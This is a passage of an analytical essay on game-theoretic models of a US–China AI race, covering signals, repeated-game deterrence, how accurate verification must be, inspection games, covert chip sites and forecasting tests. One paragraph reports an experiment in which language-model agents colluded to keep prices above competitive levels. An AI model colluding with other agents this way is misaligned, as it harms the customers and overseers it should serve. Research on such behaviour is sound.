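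Admitting evaluators takes up staff time, may delay a release, and could expose trade secrets or embarrassing results. As in the example of the open laboratory, it could also hurt an insincere company more than a sincere one, but only if the evaluators can see unreleased AI models and report what they find without the company's permission. A company with something to hide could easily accept evaluators who see only what it chooses to show them. The pledge is mostly a promise until evaluators are at work with access to unreleased models and the freedom to report on them.

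The benefits of a signal also have to be subtracted from its cost. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of the call for pacing think government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A company that doesn't intend to slow down might still admit evaluators if doing so wins customers or leads to rules that smaller competitors can't afford.

Pauses raise the same problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm may stop just to protect its own profits, and it can resume whenever it likes. This pause makes everyone safer while it lasts, but a rival can't tell from it whether the firm would hold back when racing was profitable. A pause is better evidence of willingness to restrain if the firm could have continued safely and gave up something important by stopping.

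China would learn little about the US government's intentions from an American company's signal, even a convincing one. The chip controls that Amodei paired with a slowdown would help the United States keep its lead. A US government that only wanted to win could support both the controls and the slowdown, so China has little reason to treat the package as a sign of restraint.

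## Why repeated play leaves the outcome open

If the game has more than one round, a government that doubts its rival's intentions can still influence its rival by threatening to retaliate. Suppose the two states play the running example every year, so that T = 70, R = 60, P = 50 and S = 30 are yearly payoffs. If they played only once, this would be a prisoner's dilemma and both would race. Over many years the same payoffs allow mutual restraint, but they also allow so many other outcomes that even an analyst who knew the game exactly could not predict which one would occur.

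### Grim trigger and the patience it needs

Suppose B plays the grim strategy, also called grim trigger, and races for good once A has raced. Let δ be A's discount factor. If A restrains every year it gets 60 a year, which is worth 60/(1 − δ) in total. If A races now, it gets 70 this year and 50 in every later year, because both then race. Restraint is at least as good for A when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

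which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the example this is 10/20, or 0.5. By racing, A gains 10 once and loses 10 in every later year. With δ at 0.5, A values those later losses at 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, which add up to exactly 10. The threat is also credible, because once both states expect permanent racing, neither gains by holding back.

But permanent racing from the first year is also an equilibrium. If B races every year whatever A does, A gets 50 by racing and 30 by restraining, and restraint brings it no later benefit. Patience makes restraint possible, but permanent racing remains an equilibrium whether δ is 0.5 or 0.99.

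### The folk theorem

Mutual restraint and permanent racing are only two of the possibilities. The folk theorem describes the rest. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version in which the players discount the future and make only threats they would carry out. The game must have no known last round, and players must be able to see what the others did. If both players are patient enough, any pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as some mixture of the four outcomes of a single round could produce it and each player gets more than its rival could hold it down to.

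In the running example B can hold A down to 50 by racing, and A can do the same to B. Every feasible pair that gives each state more than 50 is therefore an equilibrium result for patient enough states. Some patterns of play and their simple averages are:

| Pattern | A's average | B's average | Can patient states sustain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain every year | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| Both race every second year and restrain in between | 55 | 55 | Yes |
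| A races alone one year in five; otherwise both restrain | 62 | 54 | Yes |
| Both race every year | 50 | 50 | Yes, and so can impatient ones |
| A races alone every second year; otherwise both restrain | 65 | 45 | No |

In the third pattern, B lets A exploit it every fifth year because permanent racing would be worse. Grim trigger can enforce this if both discount factors are at least about 0.85.

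For the prisoner's dilemma, an older theorem by James Friedman would have been enough. It covers any outcome that both players prefer to a single-round equilibrium, and the punishment for a violation is to play that equilibrium forever. Fudenberg and Maskin's version matters more in chicken, where a threat to race forever isn't credible because each state would rather give way. They use a punishment of limited length that restarts if either side fails to carry it out. In the earlier chicken example, with T = 70, R = 60, S = 30 and P = 20, one year of mutual racing after each violation, followed by a return to restraint, deters cheating if δ is at least 0.25.

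With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition, which in effect lets the others punish one player and reward those who carry out the punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin show that the theorem fails in an example where three players always receive identical payoffs, so the others can't punish one player without hurting themselves equally.

Repeated-game models are hard to forecast with because almost any record of events would fit them. The same payoffs and the same patience are consistent with ten years of restraint, ten years of racing, or ten years of alternating between the two. The problem also arises outside two-choice games. Fudenberg and Koh, whose firms can change speed at any moment, work through a case in which a firm with a small lead considers slowing down at the safety threshold. If its rival catches up and then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If its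 rival never stops racing, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit by slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing again, and 0.3448 by racing immediately. The payoffs, the risk and the starting position are the same in both cases, and only the rival's strategy differs.

Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, add that predictions from these games usually assume that everyone knows the exact discount factor. They propose a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which each strategy must be the best one for every sufficiently high discount factor. This suits governments, whose ministries and voters may differ in patience. How much the stricter test narrows the prediction depends on what states can observe. If they see each other's every move, it still allows any pair of payoffs above 50 in the example. If each state instead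 has only its own private signals, with errors unrelated to the other's, the only equilibrium left is permanent racing.

### What would select one equilibrium

Other remedies use information that the payoff table lacks. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who need to coordinate often settle on an option that stands out to all of them, now called a focal point. Two governments might more easily converge on a complete halt to the largest training runs than on a 37% reduction in speed. What stands out depends on language, precedent and earlier treaties. A forecaster would have to identify beforehand what stands out in both Washington and Beijing, because almost any agreement can look obvious afterwards.

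Risk dominance seems to need no such knowledge. Of two equilibria, it selects the one whose strategy does better for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to play either. Suppose each state considers only grim trigger and permanent racing. Compared with mutual racing, a state that plays grim trigger gains 10 every year if its rival does the same, and loses 20 once if its rival races. A state that always races gains 20 once against grim trigger and nothing against another racer. At even odds, grim trigger does better only when δ is above 0.75. When δ is between 0.5 and 0.75, mutual restraint is an equilibrium but risk dominance selects racing.

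The even odds and the limit to two strategies are both assumptions about beliefs. A government with years of intelligence about its rival has no reason to start at 50%. If it is 80% sure that its rival will play grim trigger, and δ is above 0.6, it does better to play grim trigger itself.

History could supply those beliefs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe moves were faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but each one raised the player's own risk of a setback. After a minimum of five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but found no significant difference between maximums of 60% and 90%. People's attitudes to risk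 didn't predict their choices either.

The opponent's previous move was a better predictor of what players did. In the fullest analyses, which covered 338 participants, an opponent's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80 to 90%. People who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more of them later, though this result was only marginally significant after the researchers controlled for other factors. They looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need confirming. The risk in the experiment also fell only on the player who took it, while a race between states may endanger both. Even so, the results suggest that a record of past moves could give a forecaster information that the payoffs don't. That record can't explain the first move in a new rivalry.

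Fernández Domingos and Han then tried to explain the results with an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population. With strong selection, the model favours constant unsafe play when the maximum risk is low. At intermediate risk it favours opening with an unsafe move and then responding to the opponent, and at high risk it favours opening with a safe move. But the version that best fitted the participants' behaviour had very weak selection and a lot of random variation. The method also requires a population of players who copy successful players, but there are only two superpowers.

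Communication can help two governments settle on a plan. If both announce that they will play grim trigger, and each believes the other, neither gains by deviating. But they may prefer different plans. A would rather have the pattern that gives it 62 and B 54 than equal restraint, which gives each 60, so they also have to bargain over who gets more. Talking can also weaken the threat that deters cheating. Each state loses 10 a year if racing becomes permanent after a violation, so both have good reason to negotiate a return to restraint. A state that expects this forgiveness has less to fear from cheating.

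### When AGI can end the game

A rivalry over AGI may also end before any punishment occurs. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI is a one-time event, and extend their RAND model so that AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. The probability that a round passes without AGI is n. If AGI arrives, the states receive the payoffs from the single-round game. If it doesn't, they receive an interim return on any progress they have made and play again. The interim returns are T′, R′, P′ and S′, for the same four situations as before.

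Suppose first that all the interim returns are zero. If both states always restrain, each can expect R in the end. If one breaks away under grim trigger, it gets T if AGI arrives in that round and P if AGI arrives later. Restraint is at least as good when

R ≥ (1 − n)T + nP

or n ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). This is the grim trigger condition again, with the chance that the race continues in place of the discount factor. In the running example, mutual restraint survives only if the chance of AGI in each round is no higher than 50%. At 80%, a state that breaks away expects 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66, which is more than the 60 from restraint, because the game will probably be over before its rival can respond. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* rules out retaliation after AGI arrives as well.

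A "round" here is the time a rival needs to notice racing and respond. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any month. The chance that it arrives within six months is about 47%, so a rival that responds in that time can still deter racing, but over seven months the chance rises to about 52% and deterrence fails. Anything that delays discovery therefore weakens the threat, even if the rival always discovers the violation eventually.

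In the model, racing changes which country is likely to build AGI but not how soon it arrives, and restraint is harder to sustain if racing also speeds it up. If the chance of AGI in a round is 30% under mutual restraint but 60% when one state races, a state thinking of breaking away will base its decision on the 60% chance. Its expected payoff from racing is then 62, and restraint fails even though AGI looked safely distant.

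With interim returns, the condition becomes

R + [n/(1 − n)]R′ ≥ (1 − n)T + n(T′ + P + [n/(1 − n)]P′)

where n/(1 − n) is the expected number of rounds that pass without AGI. Interim returns can help or hurt. Suppose each round without AGI brings a state 10, from trade or shared research, until both start racing, and nothing after that. A state that breaks away then gives up future returns as well, and restraint survives a chance of AGI of up to about 62% per round. If racing brings 10 a round and restraint brings nothing, grim trigger fails at every value of n.

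Long timelines to AGI therefore don't guarantee restraint. When AGI is unlikely in any given round, the interim returns matter most, and restraint requires R′ to be greater than P′. Whether it is depends on facts such as whether customers pay more for reliable AI models or for the newest ones.

Abraham and colleagues also consider states that fix their pace at the start and keep to it until AGI arrives, so that neither can punish the other. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium only if

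(1 − n)(T − R) < n(R′ − T′)

If each round has a 50% chance of producing AGI, the interim return from mutual restraint has to exceed the return from racing alone by more than 10. Grim trigger needs no interim advantage at the same probability.

### A known last round

Uncertainty about when the game will end helps to sustain restraint. Suppose instead that both states know the prisoner's dilemma will last exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 neither can be punished later for racing, so both race. In round 99 both know that they will race in the next round whatever happens, so the threat of racing then deters neither, and both race again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so racing throughout is the only equilibrium outcome.

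When players know which round is the last, theory gives a definite but fragile prediction that they won't cooperate. The RAND experiment of 1950 showed that people may cooperate anyway. Fudenberg and Maskin discuss other theorists' explanation that each player suspects the other might not be calculating in the usual way.

Suppose that neither state discounts the future and that there is a 5% chance that a state is committed to grim trigger, whatever its interests. If a calculating state races, it reveals that it isn't committed and gets 20 more than the mutual racing payoff, once. If it holds back, it risks getting 20 less than that payoff in that round against another calculating state, but it has a 5% chance of getting 10 more in every remaining round. Holding back is at least as good when 78 or more rounds remain, so a 100-round game has an equilibrium in which even calculating states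 hold back for at least the first 23 rounds. If the chance of a committed rival is 10%, they hold back until at most 38 rounds remain.

This assumption makes cooperation possible again, but the model no longer predicts a single outcome. Fudenberg and Maskin show that any outcome the folk theorem allows can arise in a long enough game, depending on which kind of irrationality the model assumes, however small its probability. To predict the outcome, the analyst now has to know what odd behaviour each government suspects in the other.

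Backward induction also depends on the last round having a single equilibrium. In a stag hunt, both states may show restraint even in the last round, so restraint need not unravel. They can also threaten to end with mutual racing if either cheats earlier. Benoît and Krishna (1998) bring games with and without a fixed end into one framework and derive the folk theorems from it. In the AI race, sustaining restraint depends on whether the final rounds still contain a serious threat. In a prisoner's dilemma they don't, so restraint that works while nobody knows when AGI will arrive could fail once both governments can foresee the date.

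### What holds in every equilibrium

Some conclusions don't require choosing among equilibria. In the yearly example, permanent racing is the only equilibrium when both discount factors are below 0.5, whatever the states threaten. Fudenberg and Maskin give a prisoner's dilemma with the same cut-off. An analyst who could show that both governments were that short-sighted could use the model to predict permanent racing.

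No equilibrium can give a state less than it could guarantee itself by racing. This limits how one-sided a lasting arrangement can be. If the states otherwise restrain, A can't race alone in more than about one year in three, because B's average would fall below 50. A proposed deal that leaves China further behind than an open race would, or the United States, fails this test without any theory of focal points. (An outside payment or a threat could change the result, but only by changing the payoffs.)

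In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it is much harder to prove that rivals will race than to prove that they won't hold back forever. Suppose a firm's own progress at top speed raises its profits by 20% a year, its rival's lowers them by 10%, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Both firms start at the safety threshold, and any move above it brings a constant risk of disaster. If that risk is 4% a year, the firms can't both keep pace with safety forever in any equilibrium, because either could guarantee itself a higher payoff by racing. To prove that they will race without interruption in every equilibrium, Fudenberg and Koh also have to assume that the firms discount the future by more than 46% a year in this example. At ordinary discount rates, their theorem doesn't rule out pauses or turn-taking.

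Comparative statics, which describe how an outcome changes with one assumption, still apply in a weaker form. In the RAND example, grim trigger requires a discount factor, or level of patience, of at least 1 − c/g, where c is the shared risk and g is the gain from racing. If c rises from 10 to 15, the required discount factor falls from 0.5 to 0.25. States that were too impatient to sustain restraint may then be able to, but they can still race.

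Fudenberg and Koh study simple racing and pacing strategies. They find that greater patience, higher risk and faster safety progress each make pacing an equilibrium under the same or a wider range of conditions, and racing under the same or a narrower range. But if risk grows in proportion to a firm's distance above the safety threshold, and grows slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

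## Deriving how accurate monitoring must be

Grim trigger deters racing only if a state can tell that its rival has raced. Real monitoring misses some violations and reports some that never happened. In a repeated game, verification can be more or less accurate, and the payoffs determine how accurate it must be to sustain restraint. David Sacks, by contrast, spoke of verification as all or nothing when he rejected the idea of agreeing a slowdown with China.

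### Monitoring that misses some violations

In the yearly running example (T = 70, R = 60, P = 50, S = 30), let the detection probability d be the chance that monitoring reveals a violation within the year it happens. Suppose for now that monitoring raises no false alarms, meaning it never reports a violation by a state that complied.

If A races for one year, it gains 10 (T − R). With probability d its rival finds out, and A then loses 10 (R − P) in every later year, which is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Racing doesn't pay if the gain is no greater than d times that loss, so

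d ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P))

With a discount factor of 0.9, d must be at least 0.11. A one-in-nine chance is enough because the later losses are worth 90, nine times the gain. At δ = 0.8, d must be at least 0.25, and at δ = 0.5 it must be 1, so B has to catch every violation. A state that plans to race year after year faces the same threshold, since each year it makes the same bet again. (The formula assumes that B can't work out what A did from its own results that year.)

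Each state's patience determines how closely its rival must watch it. If A's discount factor is 0.9 and B's is 0.8, B needs only an 11% chance of catching A, but A needs a 25% chance of catching B.

Raising the shared risk, c, from 10 to 15 cuts the probability of detection needed at δ = 0.9 from 11% to about 4%, because a state gains less by cheating and loses more when punished. Once c passes 20, the game is a stag hunt, and the purpose of monitoring is to reassure states that others are cooperating rather than to deter cheating. The prospect of AGI makes cooperation harder to sustain. If there is a 20% chance each year that AGI arrives and ends the game, a δ of 0.9 is effectively 0.72, and with c at 10 the probability of detection needed rises from 11% to 39%.

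In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) derive an equivalent condition for two sellers who keep prices high and may not notice when the other undercuts them. They then had language models play the sellers. The models settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level when both could see each other's past prices, and about 7% above it when only one could. Nobody had told the models to use grim trigger, so the result suggests that poor monitoring weakens cooperation even among players who don't follow the theory's strategy. But it comes from ten runs of a simulated market and is weak evidence of how governments would behave.

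### Why false alarms cost so much

Now let f be the chance that monitoring reports a violation in a year when both states restrained. Under grim trigger, a false alarm starts permanent racing just as a real violation does. Without false alarms, mutual restraint at δ = 0.9 is worth 100 more than permanent racing. If f is 5%, it is worth only (R − P)/(1 − δ(1 − f)), or about 69, because one year it will end by mistake. By racing, a state raises the chance of losing this from f to d, so deterrence requires

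d ≥ f + (T − R)(1 − δ(1 − f)) / (δ(R − P))

At δ = 0.9, a false-alarm rate (f) of 5% raises the required detection probability (d) from 0.11 to 0.21. Half of the increase is because a state can be punished even if it complies, so only the difference between d and f deters cheating. The other half is because a state has less to lose by cheating on an agreement that false alarms will probably end anyway.

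| Discount factor | Detection needed with no false alarms | With 5% false alarms | With 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1 | impossible | impossible |

Each percentage point added to the false alarm rate f raises the required detection rate d by (T − P)/(R − P) points, which is two points here. If inspectors accept weaker evidence, they catch more violations but also accuse more innocent states. In this example, accepting weaker evidence strengthens deterrence only if d rises by more than twice as much as f.

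False alarms do harm even when deterrence works. With a 5% false-alarm rate, two states that never cheat still have a 40% chance of entering a permanent race within ten years.

### Milder punishments and longer reviews

Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a similar problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, cartel members can't see how much the others produce. When the market price drops, somebody may have cheated, or customers may have bought less. The members respond with a price war of limited length and then cooperate again. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war punishes innocent firms, but somebody would cheat if there were no price wars.

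Suppose the two states race for five years after each alarm and then return to restraint. With δ = 0.9 and 5% false alarms, the agreement is worth an average of more than 58 a year to each state, up from about 57 under grim trigger, and over the long run the states show restraint in four years out of five. But the detection rate needed to deter cheating rises from 21% to 37%, because a state that gets caught now loses less. A one-year punishment wouldn't deter cheating even if monitoring caught every violation. Milder punishment therefore reduces the harm from false alarms, but it can't make up for weak monitoring. In an AI rivalry, a state might also develop AGI before the five years of racing end.

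A review period reduces mistakes. Suppose inspectors report every month, wrongly signal a violation 5% of the time and catch a real one 30% of the time, with independent errors each month. If a single bad report in a year starts a race, inspectors catch 99% of states that cheat all year but also accuse 46% of innocent ones. With that many false alarms, no detection rate is high enough to deter cheating at δ = 0.9. If the states wait for three bad reports in a year, detection falls to 75% and false alarms fall to 2%, and deterrence then requires a detection rate of only 15%.

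Waiting for more evidence creates a loophole, though. A state with no bad reports by the end of October can race in November and December, since two bad reports can't bring the total to three. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of testing a rival's record. Testing in fixed batches of rounds can deter any pattern of cheating, but can't guarantee a low chance of false punishment over the whole game. Continuous testing can guarantee that, but only deters rivals that cheat in the same way throughout.

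### Deciding when to inspect

So far the model has assumed that monitoring happens at a fixed rate. If each inspection costs something, a state also has to decide whether to inspect, and its rival knows this. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir surveyed these games in a 2002 handbook chapter.

In a single round of the running example, B can inspect A, which lowers B's payoff by 5. An inspection always reveals racing in time for B to race too, which reduces A's payoff from racing from 70 to 50. If B were certain to inspect, A would restrain, and B would then do better by not inspecting. If B were certain not to inspect, A would race. In equilibrium, both therefore have to be unpredictable. B inspects half the time, which makes A indifferent between racing and restraint, and A races a quarter of the time, which makes B indifferent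 between inspecting and not inspecting.

If a harsher penalty left a caught violator with 30 instead of 50, A would still race a quarter of the time, but B would inspect half as often. Halving the cost of an inspection, by contrast, would halve the violations. B does better still if a treaty commits it to inspecting slightly more than half the time. A then always restrains, and B's average payoff rises from 52.5 to about 57.5, which is a good reason to write a fixed number of inspections into an agreement.

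### When one secret breakout can end the game

In a repeated game, a state that escapes detection this year can still lose its gains later, but a secret AI programme might need to escape detection only once. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this case with a leader, a follower six months behind it, and a proposed 36-month pause in which both continue safety research.

In Gan's model, each state values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. It expects full control if it races alone, none if only its rival races, and half otherwise. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither state races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Racing lowers a state's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The resulting payoffs are T = 3.2 for racing alone, R = 2.5 for mutual restraint, P = 1.0 for mutual racing and S = 0.6 for pausing alone, which make a prisoner's dilemma. R, for example,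 is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2. Gan uses different labels, writing C for mutual restraint and R for mutual racing.

The states first agree on how much monitoring to pay for, then each chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret. If only one advances and the other finds out in time, the other restarts its own programme and both get P. If the other doesn't find out in time, the breakout succeeds, and no later punishment is possible. A secret advance therefore doesn't pay if the chance of timely detection is at least

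(T − R) / (T − P)

With Gan's payoffs this is 0.7/2.2, or 32%. With the running example's payoffs it would be 50%, much higher than the 11% a year that was enough at δ = 0.9, because a state that gets caught here loses the benefits of restraint only once, rather than year after year as in the repeated game.

Findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m per month, and count only if they arrive within the response window, the time a state has to act before its rival's advance becomes decisive. For a window of w months, deterrence requires m to be at least 0.383/w. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, so w is 12 and m must be at least 0.032. At that rate, the average wait for a finding is about 31 months, much longer than most people would expect of a working inspection system.

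Monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 27m, and neither state will accept a loss greater than its gain from mutual restraint, R − P = 1.5. So m can't exceed 0.056. Monitoring at that level deters a breakout only if the window is at least 6.89 months long.

The window shrinks even if nobody cheats. In Gan's example the computing power of both countries doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up sooner:

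| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Most that both will pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

The two limits meet at month 18.9, after which the states won't pay for enough monitoring to support the pause. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause has support until month 31.8. From then on, a breakout couldn't succeed before the scheduled end of the pause, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause never has support. Support also ends earlier, at month 10.9, if a state needs two months to restart its programme after a finding. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so at the original cost the two would never agree to pause.

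### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

Even at the deterrence threshold, a state that tried to break out would succeed 68% of the time. Monitoring at that level deters a government that has these payoffs and calculates correctly, but it gives little protection against one that overestimates its chances of hiding or values winning more than its rival assumed.

A state that wants to limit a breakout's chance of success to 10% needs m to be about 0.19 at the start of the pause. That is six times what deterrence requires and more than three times what either state will accept. The highest level both will accept gives a 49% chance of timely detection. Asking whether monitoring would stop a Chinese breakout therefore sets a much higher standard than asking whether it would make a breakout unattractive, and in this example the states will accept only enough monitoring to meet the lower standard.

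The dates depend heavily on the payoffs, which Gan says are assumptions, not estimates. In a variant that uses the much higher risks of the scenario behind the model, a race that starts when the pause does carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. During the first six months, the leader would rather let a rival break out than join such a race, as in the game of chicken, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters the rival. The pause then has support only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

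Another assumption is that a breakout succeeds once the follower overtakes the paused leader. In the simulation, such a follower still loses the race, because the leader restarts when the pause ends and reaches the most advanced AI first. A breakout therefore benefits the follower only if it can use its temporary lead before the leader recovers. Even when both limits are satisfied, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, as in ordinary repeated play.

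Gan also leaves out false findings, though the same algebra can include them. If there is a 10% chance in each window that a false finding restarts the race, the detection needed rises from 32% to 39%, and the agreement is worth less to the states because it might collapse by mistake. They would then need a window of about 9.8 months, so support would end before month 12.

### Inspections that reveal too much

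Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider that cost negligible in most cases compared with the cost of an arms race or a war. They think states resist monitoring because of what else inspectors learn. For example, an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

In their model, an agreement can hold only if monitoring is transparent enough to deter cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. They prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of imperfect monitoring would always support an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat, because a state could allow more inspection until its rival was satisfied.

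The running example can include the second requirement. At δ = 0.9, lasting restraint is worth 600 to the inspecting state. Openly breaking the agreement is worth 520, from 70 once and 50 a year afterwards. The state will keep to the agreement as long as the secrets it has learned are worth less than 80. Suppose each percentage point of detection exposes secrets worth 5. Detection can then go no higher than 16%. That is enough if there are no false alarms, because the states then need 11%, but it is too low if the false alarm rate is 5%, because they then need 21%.

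In Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to bring down Saddam Hussein's government. Inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the office that had concealed the weapons programmes, but that office also ran his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. This was a false alarm in the sense used above, and Iraq's fear of the monitoring had helped to cause it.

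Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies could easily see a ship that took years to build. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, partly because civilian factories could switch to military production and partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its forces were. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem for intermediate-range missiles. They gave up the idea of inspections anywhere at any time and used a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

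These cases show that the conflict between transparency and security can prevent an agreement. They are weaker evidence of how often it does, since Coe and Vaynman chose a few cases and didn't count every failed negotiation. The argument still applies readily to AI. A data centre resembles an aircraft factory more than a battleship because it has both permitted and forbidden uses, and it may contain a country's most valuable AI secrets. Better technology doesn't necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can make both checking compliance and spying easier.

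### What AI verification can find

Whether monitoring can meet these requirements depends first on whether inspectors know where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, review eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements by controlling advanced chips. They are optimistic about monitoring sites that states have declared. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work. As a last resort, they could cut the power. Developers might also supply cryptographic proof of what they trained without revealing the model, much as the missile sensor protected permitted designs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds checks on a building's design, borrowed from nuclear inspections, to make sure it has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

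If these methods work as hoped, the chance of catching a violation at a declared site could be far above any threshold derived here. But Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether the methods are technically feasible, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or respond to a violation.

New chips should also be fairly easy to track, because only a few companies can make them. Hidden sites full of existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten measure the size of a site by how many of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would give the same computing power:

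| Size in H100 chips | Power needed | What an outside observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 megawatts | large cooling equipment, unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | about 1 megawatt | chillers like those of hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | about 0.1 megawatts | a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The 10,000-chip figure is based only on this analysis, and nobody had tried to disguise the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state does try to disguise its sites, observers can't rule out hidden ones with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though a site with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They estimate that about a million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips have no traceable owner.

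Power records might help reveal hidden sites. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. But the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so a determined state might power a hidden site without the public grid.

This evidence supports Sacks if monitoring must prevent cheating, since no method can rule out a large hidden site, but the case is much more open if monitoring only has to deter it. Koopmanschap and Barten rate methods by the size of site they can find. They don't estimate the chance of finding a concealed site within a year, which is the figure the formulas use. Still, that chance doesn't have to be high. If satellites, power records, chip sales and informants each had an independent 10% chance of exposing a site within 12 months, together they would have a 34% chance, slightly more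 than Gan's example requires at the start of a pause. That seems achievable for a site with 100,000 chips, but there is little reason to expect it for one with 1,000.

The large number of innocent sites is another problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that use more than 0.1 megawatts. If a search wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sites, it would produce roughly 3 to 13 false alarms among the larger sites and 100 to 300 among all sites above 0.1 megawatts. A satellite match should therefore prompt an inspection rather than a race. But a government that must admit foreign inspectors whenever a satellite flags a building faces the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe.

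Whether small hidden sites matter depends on how much computing power a breakout needs. One of the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten review would monitor any cluster with the power of 16 H100s, which is more than 600 times smaller than the sites satellites can reliably find. As researchers discover more efficient methods, a breakout will need fewer chips. Governments could try to restrict that research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that they comply, including some for finding covert projects, but ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits rather than by measured detection rates.

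The amount of computing that chips do per unit of power also grows about 1.6 times each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site built three years from now with the newest chips would have about four times the computing power of one built today, but would look much the same from above. Hidden programmes would therefore become harder to find during a long pause, even as Gan's shrinking window required the states to find them faster.

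## How well game theorists, experts and role-players have forecast real conflicts

The detection thresholds above hold only if the rival has the assumed payoffs and calculates correctly. A separate question is whether game theory helps anyone forecast what real people will decide. Researchers have tested this by giving game theorists descriptions of real conflicts and asking them how the conflicts ended.

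Kesten Green, a researcher in New Zealand, seems to have been the first to compare game theorists with other forecasters in this way, in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002). He also wrote to 474 addresses, most of them belonging to game theorists, to ask for evidence that game theory predicts real conflicts. He got 18 replies, none with substantial evidence.

### Six conflicts and three kinds of forecaster

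Green chose six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise:

- **Artists' Protest.** Dutch artists fought their government over financial support, and the government gave in.
- **Distribution Channel.** The appliance maker Philco proposed to sell its products through supermarkets, and won a long-term commitment.
- **55% Pay Plan.** American football players demanded a share of team owners' revenue and went on a long strike.
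- **Zenith Investment.** Managers at British Steel, who had competing interests, had to decide how many new steel plants to buy. They bought two.
- **Panalba Drug Policy.** The board of the drug company Upjohn had to choose between its own interests and those of patients who took one of its drugs. It put the company first.
- **Nurses Dispute.** Nurses went on strike over pay, and the two sides reached a compromise.

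For each conflict, every forecaster read the same description and chose from the same list of three to six possible decisions. In the football case, the choices were no strike or a short, medium or long one. A forecast counted as right only if it matched the real decision, so random guesses would have been right 27% of the time on average.

Green emailed 558 people, mostly members of the Game Theory Society, and 21 of them made 99 forecasts. These 21 had a median of about six years' experience and spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict. Another 290 people with no special knowledge, many of them students, made 207 forecasts using only their own judgement.

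A further 933 people, mostly students, acted out the conflicts. Each read a description of one character and played that character throughout. They then read about the conflict, formed groups with one person in each role, and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time. In the Nurses Dispute, each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. If the two sides hadn't agreed within half an hour, they had to accept the mediator's help. Each group's decision was its forecast, for 158 in all. Nobody gave the players a payoff table or told them what a rational person in their position would do.

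These are the percentages of correct forecasts:

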